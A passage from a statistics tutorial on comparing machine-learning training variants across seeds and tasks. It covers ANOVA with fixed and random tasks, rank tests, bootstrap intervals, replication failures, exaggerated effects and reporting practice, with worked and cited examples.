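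The study's evidence of stability across seeds was F(49, 13850) = 0.285, with p above .999. As explained earlier, F is probably this low because differences between people inflate the error term. The expected mean squares show how:

- between seeds: σ²(residual) + 278σ²(seed)
- within seeds: σ²(residual) + σ²(person)

If the seeds had no effect, an F of 0.285 would mean that differences between people made up about 72% of the variation within seeds.

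The published counts fit this explanation. On average, a seed produced matches for 252.8 of the 278 people, with a standard deviation of 2.6 between seeds. If matches were independent, each with probability .909, the standard deviation would be 4.8. The ratio of the two variances is about .29, almost the same as the reported F.

With people as blocks, the error term would have 13,573 degrees of freedom. The blocked F would be about 1.0 if people accounted for 72% of the sum of squares within seeds, and 1.4 (p ≈ .035) if they accounted for 80%. So the reported F is compatible with a significant effect of the seed.

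But even a non-significant blocked test wouldn't show that the result is stable. A better analysis estimates how much the result varies and compares that with a limit set in advance. The standard deviation of 2.6 people is 0.9 percentage points of the match rate, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.1 points, assuming roughly normal counts. If the researchers had decided beforehand that a standard deviation below 2 points counted as stable, the data would support their conclusion. A run with a new seed would probably match between 248 and 258 people.

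That stability applies only when the search for the best noise setting is repeated for each seed. The paper's main result, that it could match 97.8% of the people, uses the best of the 50 seeds at each person's chosen setting. The median over the same seeds and settings gives 55.8%, so the seed matters a great deal once the setting is fixed.

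## Comparing variants on several tasks

Most papers compare their variants on more than one task. Running a separate test for each task raises the chance of a false positive and may produce a different winner each time, so teams often want one analysis that covers all the tasks. They can use a two-factor ANOVA, a rank-based test, or an interval around an aggregate score.

### Variants, tasks and interactions

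In a two-way design, a team trains every variant several times on every task. Each combination of a variant and a task is a cell. Suppose a team trains variants A, B and C on four tasks, with three runs per cell and a different seed for each of the 36 runs. The table shows the mean of each cell.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 66 | 68 | 79 | 67 |
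| B | 58.3 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 68.3 |
| C | 65 | 64 | 82 | 81 | 73 |
| C − A | 10 | −2 | 14 | 2 | 6 |

C beats A by 6 points on average, but the gap ranges from −2 to 14 across tasks. Variant and task interact when the true differences between variants change from task to task. Without an interaction, every gap in the last row would be 6, apart from noise.

The interaction is how far each cell mean departs from its predicted value, which is the variant mean plus the task mean minus the grand mean. For A on task 1, the prediction is 67 + 59.4 − 69.4 = 57 and the observed mean is 55, which is 2 points lower. The squared deviations sum to 80 over the twelve cells. Multiplying by the three runs per cell gives an interaction sum of squares of 240, with (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom. The error term comes from the variation between runs within each cell.

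| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | 2 | 120 |
| Task | 3 | 750 |
| Variant × task | 6 | 40 |
| Runs within cells (error) | 24 | 20 |

The large mean square for tasks only means that some tasks are easier than others. The interaction test gives F(6, 24) = 40/20 = 2.0 and p = .105, which isn't significant. With three seeds per cell, though, a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that the variants differ by the same amount on every task.

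### These four tasks or tasks of this kind

The test for variants depends on what the team wants to claim. If the claim covers only these four tasks, the tasks are a fixed factor. The only uncertainty is then in the scores new seeds would give, so the error mean square is the right denominator, which gives F(2, 24) = 120/20 = 6.0, p = .008.

If the claim covers tasks of this kind, the four tasks are a sample and count as a random factor. Another team might pick four tasks that suit A. The expected mean squares show how this affects the test. Write σ² for the variance between runs and σ²ᵢ for the variance of the interaction:

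- variant: σ² + 3σ²ᵢ, plus a term that is zero if the variants are equally good on average
- variant × task: σ² + 3σ²ᵢ
- error: σ²

If the variants are equally good on average, the mean square for variants should be close to the interaction mean square, not the error mean square. The correct test is therefore F(2, 6) = 120/40 = 3.0, p = .125. Averaging the three runs in each cell and treating the tasks as blocks, as in the earlier analysis with shared seeds, gives the same result. Using F(2, 24) for the wider claim would be pseudoreplication, because 36 runs on four tasks provide only four observations of how the variants compare on a task.

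Extra seeds help less with the wider claim. Using the interaction mean square, the standard error of the difference between two variants is √(2 × 40/12), or 2.6 points. If the mean squares are accurate, running unlimited seeds on the same four tasks would reduce it to 1.8 points, and so would adding four tasks with three seeds per cell.

Papers usually make the wider claim. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) describes the purpose of such comparisons as making claims about data sets that nobody has tested yet. A paper that concludes that C is a better training method, without naming the tasks, makes this kind of claim and needs the test that gave p = .125. Researchers rarely draw benchmark tasks at random, and even that test is optimistic if the tasks are unrepresentative. A team with only a few tasks can report the fixed-task result and name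 the tasks in its conclusion.

The random-task test also assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference between two variants has the same variance across tasks for every pair. Here that variance is 53 for C and A but 13 for each pair that includes B. A paired t-test on the four differences between C and A avoids this assumption and gives t(3) = 1.64, p = .20.

### Ranking the variants on each task

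Averaging over tasks also assumes that a point is worth the same on every task, which is doubtful when one task has scores from 0 to 1 and another has scores in the thousands. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, proposed using ranks instead, and considered ANOVA unsuitable mainly because sphericity can't be taken for granted. Demšar had also reviewed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Between a quarter and a half used some statistical procedure to compare methods overall, and those that used a significance test almost always chose a pairwise t-test.

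The Friedman test ranks the k variants separately on each of N tasks, with 1 for the best, and compares their average ranks Rⱼ:

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If the test is significant, the Nemenyi test compares pairs. Two variants differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

At α = .05, q is 2.343 for three variants and 2.569 for four. N is the number of tasks, regardless of how many runs each task has, so these tests treat tasks as the sample.

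In the example, the average ranks are 1.25 for C, 2.25 for A and 2.5 for B. The Friedman statistic is 3.5, with an exact p-value of .27. The largest gap between average ranks is 1.25, which is below the critical difference of 1.66. The Friedman p-value is higher than the .125 from ANOVA partly because ranks ignore the size of the differences between scores.

Demšar's example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The average ranks were 3.14 for the untuned version, 2.00 and 2.89 for the versions with one setting tuned, and 1.96 for the version with both tuned. The overall test, with a correction that makes it less conservative, was significant (the uncorrected χ² was 9.28). However, the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any pair, because the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. If the plan had been to compare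 the tuned versions only with the untuned one, the critical difference would have been 1.16, and the version with both settings tuned would have been significantly better.

Researchers still use this procedure. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain activity measured with near-infrared light, applies the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to one mean per model and task. It leaves out a task that shares data with another, and repeats the analysis after averaging results across tasks from the same data collection, because such tasks may not be independent. *MARS* (2026), which proposes ranks that reflect the size of differences, notes that the Nemenyi test often misses differences when there are few data sets.

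### How other systems affect the ranks of A and B

A more serious problem is that the conclusion about two systems depends on which others are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows this with invented accuracies on 20 data sets.

| System | Data sets 1–10 | Data sets 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
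| C | 55 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 85 |
| E | 65 | 90 |

A and B are equally good on average, and a test of those two alone gives p = 1. When all five systems are ranked, C, D and E all fall between A and B on the first ten data sets, so B finishes four places ahead. On the other ten, no system falls between them, and A finishes one place ahead. B's average rank is therefore 1.5 places better than A's. With the correction used here, the critical difference is 1.4, so B counts as significantly better.

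A research team can unintentionally exaggerate its method's advantage in the rankings by adding several weaker versions of that method to the comparison. These versions tend to rank just below the original. When the method beats a competitor, they may fall between the two and widen the lead, whereas a competitor that beats the method leads by only one place.

The other systems in a ranking can also hide a difference between two systems. In a simulation with 20 data sets, a sign test of two systems whose means differed by 1.5 standard deviations had a power of .94. With three much better systems added to the ranking, the rank-based test had a power of .046 for the same pair. Benavoli and colleagues also compared seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. The difference between two forms of the naive Bayes classifier was significant in seven of the ten possible groups of four that included both.

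They suggest comparing each pair of systems with a test that uses only those two systems' scores, and correcting for the number of pairs. The test can be the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two systems by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. For the two classifiers, the Wilcoxon test gives p = .0002 regardless of which other systems are in the comparison.

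With four tasks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value of the Wilcoxon test is 2/16 = .125, the same as for the sign-flip test with four seeds. A team needs at least seven tasks to find a significant difference among three variants after Holm's correction.

The correction for the number of pairs still depends on the other systems. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, compared time-series classifiers on 108 data sets using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. Replacing one weaker competitor with another reversed the order of two classifiers by average rank and made the difference between them significant. The pair's p-value did not change, but Holm's threshold for it depends on how many other pairs have smaller p-values. They recommend publishing a table of pairwise results that stay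 the same whichever systems a study adds.

### Aggregate scores with intervals

Many reinforcement learning researchers use tools that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 as an alternative to significance tests. Their method first puts scores from all tasks on a common scale. On Atari video games, for example, a normalised score of 0 matches an agent that plays at random, and 1 matches an average human player.

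It then summarises all runs on all tasks by their interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of the scores. With four tasks and three runs each, the IQM drops the three lowest and three highest of the twelve scores and averages the other six. The IQM is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. But an improvement that affects only the worst quarter of runs, perhaps all on the hardest task, may not change the IQM.

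A stratified bootstrap gives the interval:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the original experiment had, at random and with replacement, from that task's own runs.
2. Calculate the IQM of the new set of scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits of a 95% interval.

Two other tools give more detail than a single number. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. A variant whose curve is higher everywhere is better at every level, but the curves often cross. The probability of improvement is the Vargha–Delaney measure averaged over tasks, so it estimates how often a run of one variant beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. It doesn't measure the size of the improvement. For several published improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, this probability was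 only 50 to 70%.

### A hundred runs of Atari 100k

The main evidence for these tools comes from the Atari 100k benchmark, in which an agent has only two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. Most published results used three or five runs and compared algorithms by their median score over the games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the 100 to see what a team doing the usual number of runs would have reported.

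The medians varied so much that the published values were often far from the value expected over many experiments. The algorithm DER appeared to be better than OTR, although the published medians had suggested the opposite. The sample median was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor.

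To measure how many runs a comparison needs, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Comparing medians took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer runs and had much narrower intervals.

Researchers now use these tools regularly, often with very few seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests trained agents on simplified versions of 17 Atari games, such as a road-crossing game with stationary cars. It reports IQMs with 95% intervals from three trained agents per algorithm. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate computer applications. Its performance profiles show the share of applications on which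 each model reaches a given success rate.

### Why three runs give intervals that are too narrow

The recommendation to use the bootstrap with three to ten runs applies to the stratified bootstrap, which combines runs from many tasks. Colas and colleagues advise never using a bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs, but they studied comparisons on a single task. Agarwal and colleagues also consider the bootstrap less useful on a single task when there are few runs.

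With three runs on a single task, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement. One of them, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest score three times, so the 2.5th percentile of the resampled means is the lowest score. Likewise, the 97.5th percentile is the highest score. If the true distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean in a quarter of experiments, so the "95%" interval between these scores contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

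*How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses a bootstrap of this kind to compare two ways of training language-model agents on three benchmarks. It resamples the three training seeds and then the test items within each seed. It reports that all three intervals for the difference exclude zero, but that their coverage is only approximate. If the noise from test items were negligible, an interval would exclude zero whenever the same method won with all three seeds, which happens one time in four when the methods are equally good. The agreement between the three benchmarks is therefore better evidence than any single interval.

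Part of the problem is that the bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole population. In effect, it divides the sum of squares by n, but estimating the variance from a sample requires dividing by n − 1. The bootstrap standard error of a mean is therefore too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). For the five scores of variant A in the first example, it is 1.79 instead of 2.00. With three runs, the factor is √(2/3) = .82, so the standard error is 18% too small.

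The bootstrap interval also doesn't widen to account for how poorly three runs estimate the spread, as a t-interval does. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. On two tasks, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the interval from all 20.

Combining many tasks fixes much of this. With three runs on each of 26 games, chance overestimates of the spread on some games offset underestimates on others. There are also so many possible resamples that the limits no longer depend on single runs.

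But combining tasks doesn't remove the factor of √(2/3). *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the bias depends on the size of each stratum, here the number of runs on one task, and not on the total sample size. In its example of a British survey on welfare cheating with two people per stratum, the standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2) regardless of the number of strata. With three runs per task, a 95% interval for the mean over many tasks is 18% too narrow and contains the true value about 89% of the time. This rises to about 92% with five runs per task and about 94% with ten. This is consistent with tests on the Atari runs, in which the intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with ten.

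For the mean, a team can correct the bias by multiplying the width of the interval by √(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.22 for three runs. It can also calculate the interval from the error mean square of a two-way ANOVA, which already divides by the degrees of freedom. In the four-task example, the ANOVA interval for C's lead over A on those tasks is 6 ± 2.06 × √(2 × 20/12), or 2.2 to 9.8 points.

Combining tasks also does not extend the claim to new tasks. The stratified bootstrap keeps every task in every resample, so it treats tasks as fixed. Resampling the tasks as well gives much wider intervals on Atari. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* used simulations based on its own data to measure the effect of leaving out a source of variation. Intervals computed by resampling only repeated attempts at the same tasks contained the true score for the whole suite 17% of the time. Also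 resampling the applications' starting configurations raised this to 56%, still far below 95%.

### Uncertainty about an average and variation between runs

Even an accurate interval around an IQM doesn't show how much one run is likely to differ from the next. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that such intervals describe uncertainty about an aggregate and shrink towards zero as runs are added, while the variation between runs stays the same. On the pendulum task mentioned earlier, more runs would narrow the interval around PPO's average, but about three runs in ten would still fail. Someone who plans to train the system only once needs to know this failure rate.

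To describe the variation, they propose dividing the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores by the range of scores possible on the task. They calculated this from 100 runs per task. Five runs are too few to give a useful estimate of a 5th percentile, so a team with so few should show the score of every run. For learning curves, Colas and colleagues similarly recommend plotting every run when there are fewer than about ten.

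## Why results from few seeds fail to replicate

One team may publish a clear difference between two variants that a second team fails to find. The cause may be the seeds, the code, the tasks, or how the first team chose what to publish. Training more models solves only some of these problems.

### Three ways to repeat an experiment

The narrowest replication changes only the seeds and keeps the same code, settings and tasks. A broader one uses another programmer's implementation of the same algorithm. The broadest applies the method to new tasks or a new underlying model.

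When only the seed varies between runs, a p-value applies only to a repeat with new seeds. In the running example, the run-to-run variance of 20 does not include variation between codebases or tasks, because neither changed. A result with p = .0001 can therefore disappear in another codebase even if the original statistics were correct.

### The chance of a second significant result

After a result with p = .047, the chance that a repeat with the same code will be significant is the repeat's power, which depends on the true effect. The p-value doesn't make that chance 95%. For variants A, B and C with five new runs each, the noncentrality parameter is λ = 15η²/(1 − η²), where η² is the population value.

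| What is assumed to be exactly right | Population η² | λ | Chance that the repeat is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed η² | .40 | 10 | 70% |
| The observed means and variance | .35 | 8 | 60% |
| The corrected estimate, ω² | .29 | 6 | 47% |

The first two rows differ because the observed η² uses the within-variant sum of squares, 240, whereas a true variance of 20 over fifteen runs corresponds to 300. The last row is the most realistic because ω² removes most of the bias, and it gives a repeat about an even chance of being significant. Even that estimate is uncertain, since the 90% interval for η² ran from .004 to .58, and the chance of a significant repeat would be 5% at the lower limit and 95% at the upper.

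A repeat can miss the significance threshold and still support the original finding. If the true means are 66, 70 and 74, C beats A in more than 99% of repeats, and all three variants finish in the same order in about 84%, but F is significant in only 60%. Comparing the two estimates is therefore better than comparing the two p-values. The original gap between C and A was 8 points with a standard error of 2.83, and a repeat of the same size has the same standard error, so the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 4. A gap anywhere from about −0.7 to 16.7 points in the repeat, such as a 3-point lead for C, would be compatible with the first result.

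### Why significant results are too large

A test with low power gives a significant result mostly when chance has enlarged the difference. With three variants and three runs of each, η² must be at least .63 to be significant, so if the true value is .14, every significant result overstates it more than fourfold. The table shows the average η² among significant results when the true f is 0.4 (η² of about .14).

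| Runs per variant | Power | Average η² of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .12 | .73 |
| 5 | .21 | .51 |
| 10 | .44 | .30 |
| 22 | .82 | .19 |

Part of this excess is the ordinary bias of η². With three runs per variant, η² averages .35 across all experiments. Selecting only the significant ones raises the average to .73. Replacing η² with ω² doesn't solve the problem, because a significant result from three runs per variant always has an ω² of at least .48.

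The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude, in 2014. They also described type S errors, in which a significant result has the wrong sign. Suppose C is truly 1 point better than A, each variant has five runs, and the test treats the standard deviation of 4.5 points as known. About 6% of experiments then give a significant result, with an average gap of 6.7 points, and in 16% of those A appears better. If C is 2 points better, the wrong-sign share falls to about 3.5%, and at 4 points it is close to zero. Wrong signs are therefore a danger mainly when the true difference is very small compared with the noise, but exaggeration also affects much larger differences. Dhar and colleagues also list exaggerated effects among the known consequences of small samples.

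Reporting only the best of several variants has the same effect, even without a significance test. If a team trains ten equally good variants five times each and reports the best, the reported mean will be about 3.1 points too high on average, given the spread in the running example. The mean of five new runs of that variant would not have this bias.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, report a real gap that shrank with more seeds. They trained a model on worked demonstrations of tool use, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. In the main run, keeping only the demonstrations with the most reasoning before each tool call raised accuracy from 66.24 to 69.75, a gain of 3.51 points. Over three seeds, including the main run, the average gain was 2.11, so the two new seeds must have averaged about 1.4. The gain shrank on all five benchmarks, but they all test the same trained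 models, so these aren't five separate confirmations.

The filtered data still scored higher with every seed, so the direction of the effect held. An ordinary t-test on the three-seed results gives p of about .03, and Welch's test gives about .07. The paper's comparisons with other ways of choosing demonstrations are less reliable. A random subset, matched to the filtered one in its mix of examples, scored 68.39 in a single run, only 1.36 points below the filtered subset's main run. The unfiltered data averaged 68.1 on its two new seeds.

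### Ten identical runs in two groups

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = .0016.

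Henderson and colleagues report t = −9.09 and p = .0016 for two groups of five runs, but a single t-test on the final scores with that t would give a p-value of about .00002. They describe their result as an average over the whole of training, so it isn't a test of ten final scores. They also don't explain how they chose the split. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and putting the five best against the five worst typically gives a t of about 4 even when the runs differ only by seed. The example shows how different two averages of five runs can look, but it doesn't show that t-tests on seeds produce too many false positives, because a random split would still be significant only about 5% of the time.

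Three years later, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues modelled the whole benchmarking process and found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all affected results markedly. An experiment that varies only the seed, with one data split and one set of hyperparameters, therefore measures only part of the variation that another team will encounter. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) cites both this paper and Henderson and colleagues' work, and applies the same concern to the newer practice of sorting training questions by difficulty according to how often a model answers them correctly in a few attempts. A new set of attempts may sort the questions differently.

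### How much seeds change language models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change in data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

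The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with a power of .90 would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not run that many seeds in either case. Even the range of 7.7 points is too lenient a threshold for comparing single runs. If the true standard deviation is 4.4, the gap between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 6.2, and one in twenty such gaps will exceed 12 points.

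Formatting may partly explain the low score. In that run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the scoring program needs, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Other measurements varied little across the runs: all three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. Seed variance in one outcome is therefore a poor guide to seed variance in another, even for the same training runs.

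The same noise also weakens claims that a method has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that data selection does nothing, because a model trained on selected examples scored 69.5 and one trained on random examples scored 69.0. With single runs and a standard deviation near 4.4 points, a half-point gap doesn't show that selection has no effect, any more than a six-point gap would show that it has one. The one accuracy effect they kept, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, is smaller than the range across their seeds but still convincing (p = .0008 in a permutation test), because it is based on 15 separately trained models.

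Some well-known results on seeds concern a different source of noise, the random sampling of answers from a finished model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the sampling seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, and varied most on AIME'24, a 30-problem competition test where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't be more than 9.1 points, so the highest figures are more likely to be ranges.

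Several small models that other teams reported improving with reinforcement learning scored within this noise of the model they started from. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's score varying by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten test runs on such small benchmarks, which makes a finished model's score more precise.

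Reinforcement learning adds its own variation between trained models. *What Broke & Why* is the source of the 5-point standard deviation used in an earlier power calculation, which is similar to the Greek result, but several other 2026 studies found far less:

- *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to develop machine-learning software. Three runs of its baseline scored 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8, and the new method averaged 20.8 points more.
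- Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs under stricter and looser tests. With 32 billion parameters, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of half a point or less across three seeds. With 7 billion it was 0.7 to 1.0.
- Xiao and colleagues, whose VEP-RL experiment appeared earlier, had standard deviations of about a third of a point for both methods.

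The table compares the spread with the difference under study, all in percentage points.

| Study | Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Difference under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Accuracy in Greek | 4.4 | 6.9 at most |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy over five benchmarks | 1.08 and 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | Programs exceeding time or memory limits | 1.3 and 0.9 | 8.6 |
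| *MLToolBench* | Tasks completed | 1.0 (baseline) | 20.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Accuracy over 14 benchmarks | 0.32 and 0.34 | 3.15 |

Every standard deviation in the table comes from three runs, so its 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The difference between the first and last rows is still probably real, because the interval for 0.32 ends at 2.0 points and the interval for 4.4 starts at 2.3.

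Several things could explain the contrast. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces noise from individual questions. The Greek experiment also varied the initial weights of the small add-on network it trained, whereas all runs of *MLToolBench* and of Xiao and colleagues started from one shared model and varied only the reinforcement-learning stage.

Three runs of each variant are enough for a power of .80 when the gap is about three standard deviations. The gaps in the last three rows are well above that, so selection can't exaggerate them much. More runs would also take Zheng and colleagues a lot of computing time, since one run of their 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning alone took about 11,000 GPU hours.

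It also helps if the result holds on the extra seeds alone. *LIFE-VLR* (2026), on training models to reason about images, took its main results from one seed and then ran two more. The new method won 25 of 27 comparisons, counting each of nine benchmarks once per seed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only three pairs of training runs. A better check in the same paper leaves out the original seed, which someone could have chosen for its good result. The gain averaged over the two new seeds was positive on every benchmark.

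### The same algorithm in different code

A comparison can hold up over any number of seeds and still fail when someone else implements the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, and the largest standard error was 317. Such differences came from code details that papers often omit.

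Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. To test that assumption, they trained agents on 56 Atari games with five implementations of PPO, using the same settings and five runs per game. Agents from three implementations did better than a professional human tester in half of their runs, while agents from the other two did so in less than 15%.

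They then compared the three better implementations on each game by one-way ANOVA. Each test had three groups of five runs, the same design as the running example. Nine of the 56 tests were significant at α = .05, where chance alone would produce about three. Four remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 56 tests. The three implementations had looked equally good when averaged over all games.

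Some of the differences came from a single setting. The Baselines implementation let games run past 108,000 frames, where the other two stopped them. On Atlantis it scored about 2.1 million, against 0.9 million for each of the others. With the same limit it scored 0.85 million, and the difference was no longer significant. Two other games changed in the same way, while two further discrepancies in the code did not matter. Six games still had p-values below .05, but only ChopperCommand remains significant after Bonferroni correction. Baselines scored 914 on that game and the others scored more than 5,500, but Hundal and colleagues didn't find out why.

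They also repeated part of a 2017 study of the algorithm DDPG with different code. The original study had recommended a particular network size, reward scale and batch size, but only the batch size was again clearly best. Hundal and colleagues conclude that changing the implementation flipped two of three outcomes, which overstates their evidence. The recommended network size and reward scale failed to beat the alternatives reliably over five runs, but neither became clearly worse, and the new seeds alone might have caused this. Rerunning the original code with new seeds as well would separate the effect of the seeds from that of the code.

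A new task can reverse a result. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah and TRPO 1,255. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, DDPG scored 1,632 and TRPO 2,965. The two algorithms' 95% intervals don't overlap on either task, so both results are fairly clear, but someone who saw only one would expect the wrong algorithm to win on the other task. In Hu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, by contrast, the filtered data also gave results that were 1.68 points better with a different model, although they trained that model only once on each dataset.

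### Tuning, chosen seeds and missing runs

Teams usually try many hyperparameter settings for their own method but run the baseline with its default settings, which can create a difference that the method itself doesn't explain. Settings can have large effects. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network of PPO on HalfCheetah, its average score fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Dhar and colleagues note that reporting only scores can conceal how much effort went into development. They describe a remedy from earlier work, plotting performance against the number of settings tried.

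Suppose a method is no better than the baseline, but its team trains it once with each of 20 settings and keeps the best. The true quality of the settings has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 4.5, as in the running example. On average, the winning score is about 10 points above that of a typical setting. When the team retrains the winner with new seeds, about 7 of those points disappear because they were luck. The other 3 remain however many seeds the team uses, because the chosen setting really is better. This remaining gain comes from tuning, and the baseline might have gained as much from the same search.

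Choosing seeds is harder to justify. Henderson and colleagues complain that papers commonly report only the best few of their runs. Reporting the best five of ten raises the average by about 0.74 standard deviations, or 3.3 points in the running example, and makes the scores look more consistent than they are. The resulting F statistic has no valid p-value. *MLToolBench* avoids this problem by scoring the final checkpoint of every run, without selecting seeds or checkpoints by their test results. Using consecutive seeds, such as the 42, 43 and 44 in several studies above, leaves less room for choice but doesn't rule out selection unless the team also reports every run it started.

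Missing runs can distort a comparison even when nobody intends to mislead. A team may assume that a collapsed run had a bug and restart it with another seed. If 30% of a new variant's runs fail with a score near zero and the rest score 80, its true mean is about 56. After the restarts, the published mean is 80, and anyone who keeps the failures will be unable to reproduce it. Publishing only the comparisons that reach significance also exaggerates the average published difference, even when every paper reports all its runs.

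### Which problems more seeds solve

| Problem | Effect of more seeds | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A real difference that the repeat misses | Solves it | Less noisy scores |
| Exaggerated size or wrong sign | Solves it if the new runs are analysed separately | Publishing results whatever the p-value |
| Unequal tuning | Removes only the part due to luck | The same tuning budget for every variant |
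| Chosen seeds or discarded runs | None if the team keeps choosing | A list of seeds fixed in advance, with every run reported |
| Differences between implementations | None | A second codebase |
| Differences between tasks or models | None | More tasks or models |

If a claim is about an algorithm rather than one program, some of the runs may be better used on a second implementation. Suppose the true gap between C and A varies across implementations with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the run-to-run variance is 20. Ten runs of each variant in one codebase estimate the average gap over all implementations with a standard error of √(4 + 16), or 4.5 points. Unlimited runs in that codebase would reduce it only to 4.0. The same 20 runs split across two codebases, with five of each variant in each, give √((8 + 16)/2), or 3.5 points.

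## Writing the result up and checking someone else's

The line F(2, 12) = 4.00, p = .047, η² = .40 leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge variants A, B and C. A full report of the same fifteen runs fits in three short paragraphs. Both the scores and the plan described in the report are invented.

> Each variant had five runs, and all fifteen runs used different seeds. The scores, in percent of test tasks solved, were 60, 64, 66, 68 and 72 for A (the baseline), 64, 68, 70, 72 and 76 for B, and 68, 72, 74, 76 and 80 for C. The means were 66, 70 and 74, and the standard deviation was 4.47 points for each variant, calculated with n − 1. A one-way ANOVA of the run scores, assuming equal variances, gave F(2, 12) = 4.00, p = .047, η² = .40 and ω² = .29 (90% interval for the population value .004 to .58). C scored 8 points more than A (95% interval 0.5 to 15.5, by Tukey's method for all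 three pairs). B scored 4 points more than A, and C 4 points more than B (−3.5 to 11.5 in both cases). The plan, dated before the first run, specified the ANOVA, Tukey's method and α = .05. The compute budget allowed five runs per variant, which gives a power of .60 if the true means are 4 points apart and the standard deviation is 4.5. No run failed, and the analysis includes every run that started.

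With the individual scores, a reader can repeat the analysis under other assumptions. Someone who doubts that the variances are equal can run Welch's F-test, get p = .073 and see that the significant result depends on that assumption. A reader could also spot a failed run, which a mean and standard deviation can hide. The differences in points help someone decide whether C is worth its extra cost, and the intervals show how uncertain those differences are.

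An exact p-value lets readers apply their own threshold, the degrees of freedom show how many observations the test used, and ω² corrects the upward bias of η². Kroes and Finley also recommend giving the formula for each effect size and putting the full ANOVA table in the supplement. Readers can calculate whichever effect size they need from the table's sums of squares.

The last paragraph of the report covers choices that readers can't infer from the numbers. Fixing the number of runs in advance rules out adding seeds until the result is significant. Naming the test in advance matters because four reasonable omnibus tests of these scores give p-values from .047 to .073. Readers need the statement about failed runs to know whether 74 is C's average over all runs or only over those where training succeeded.

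### What checklists and reporting standards cover

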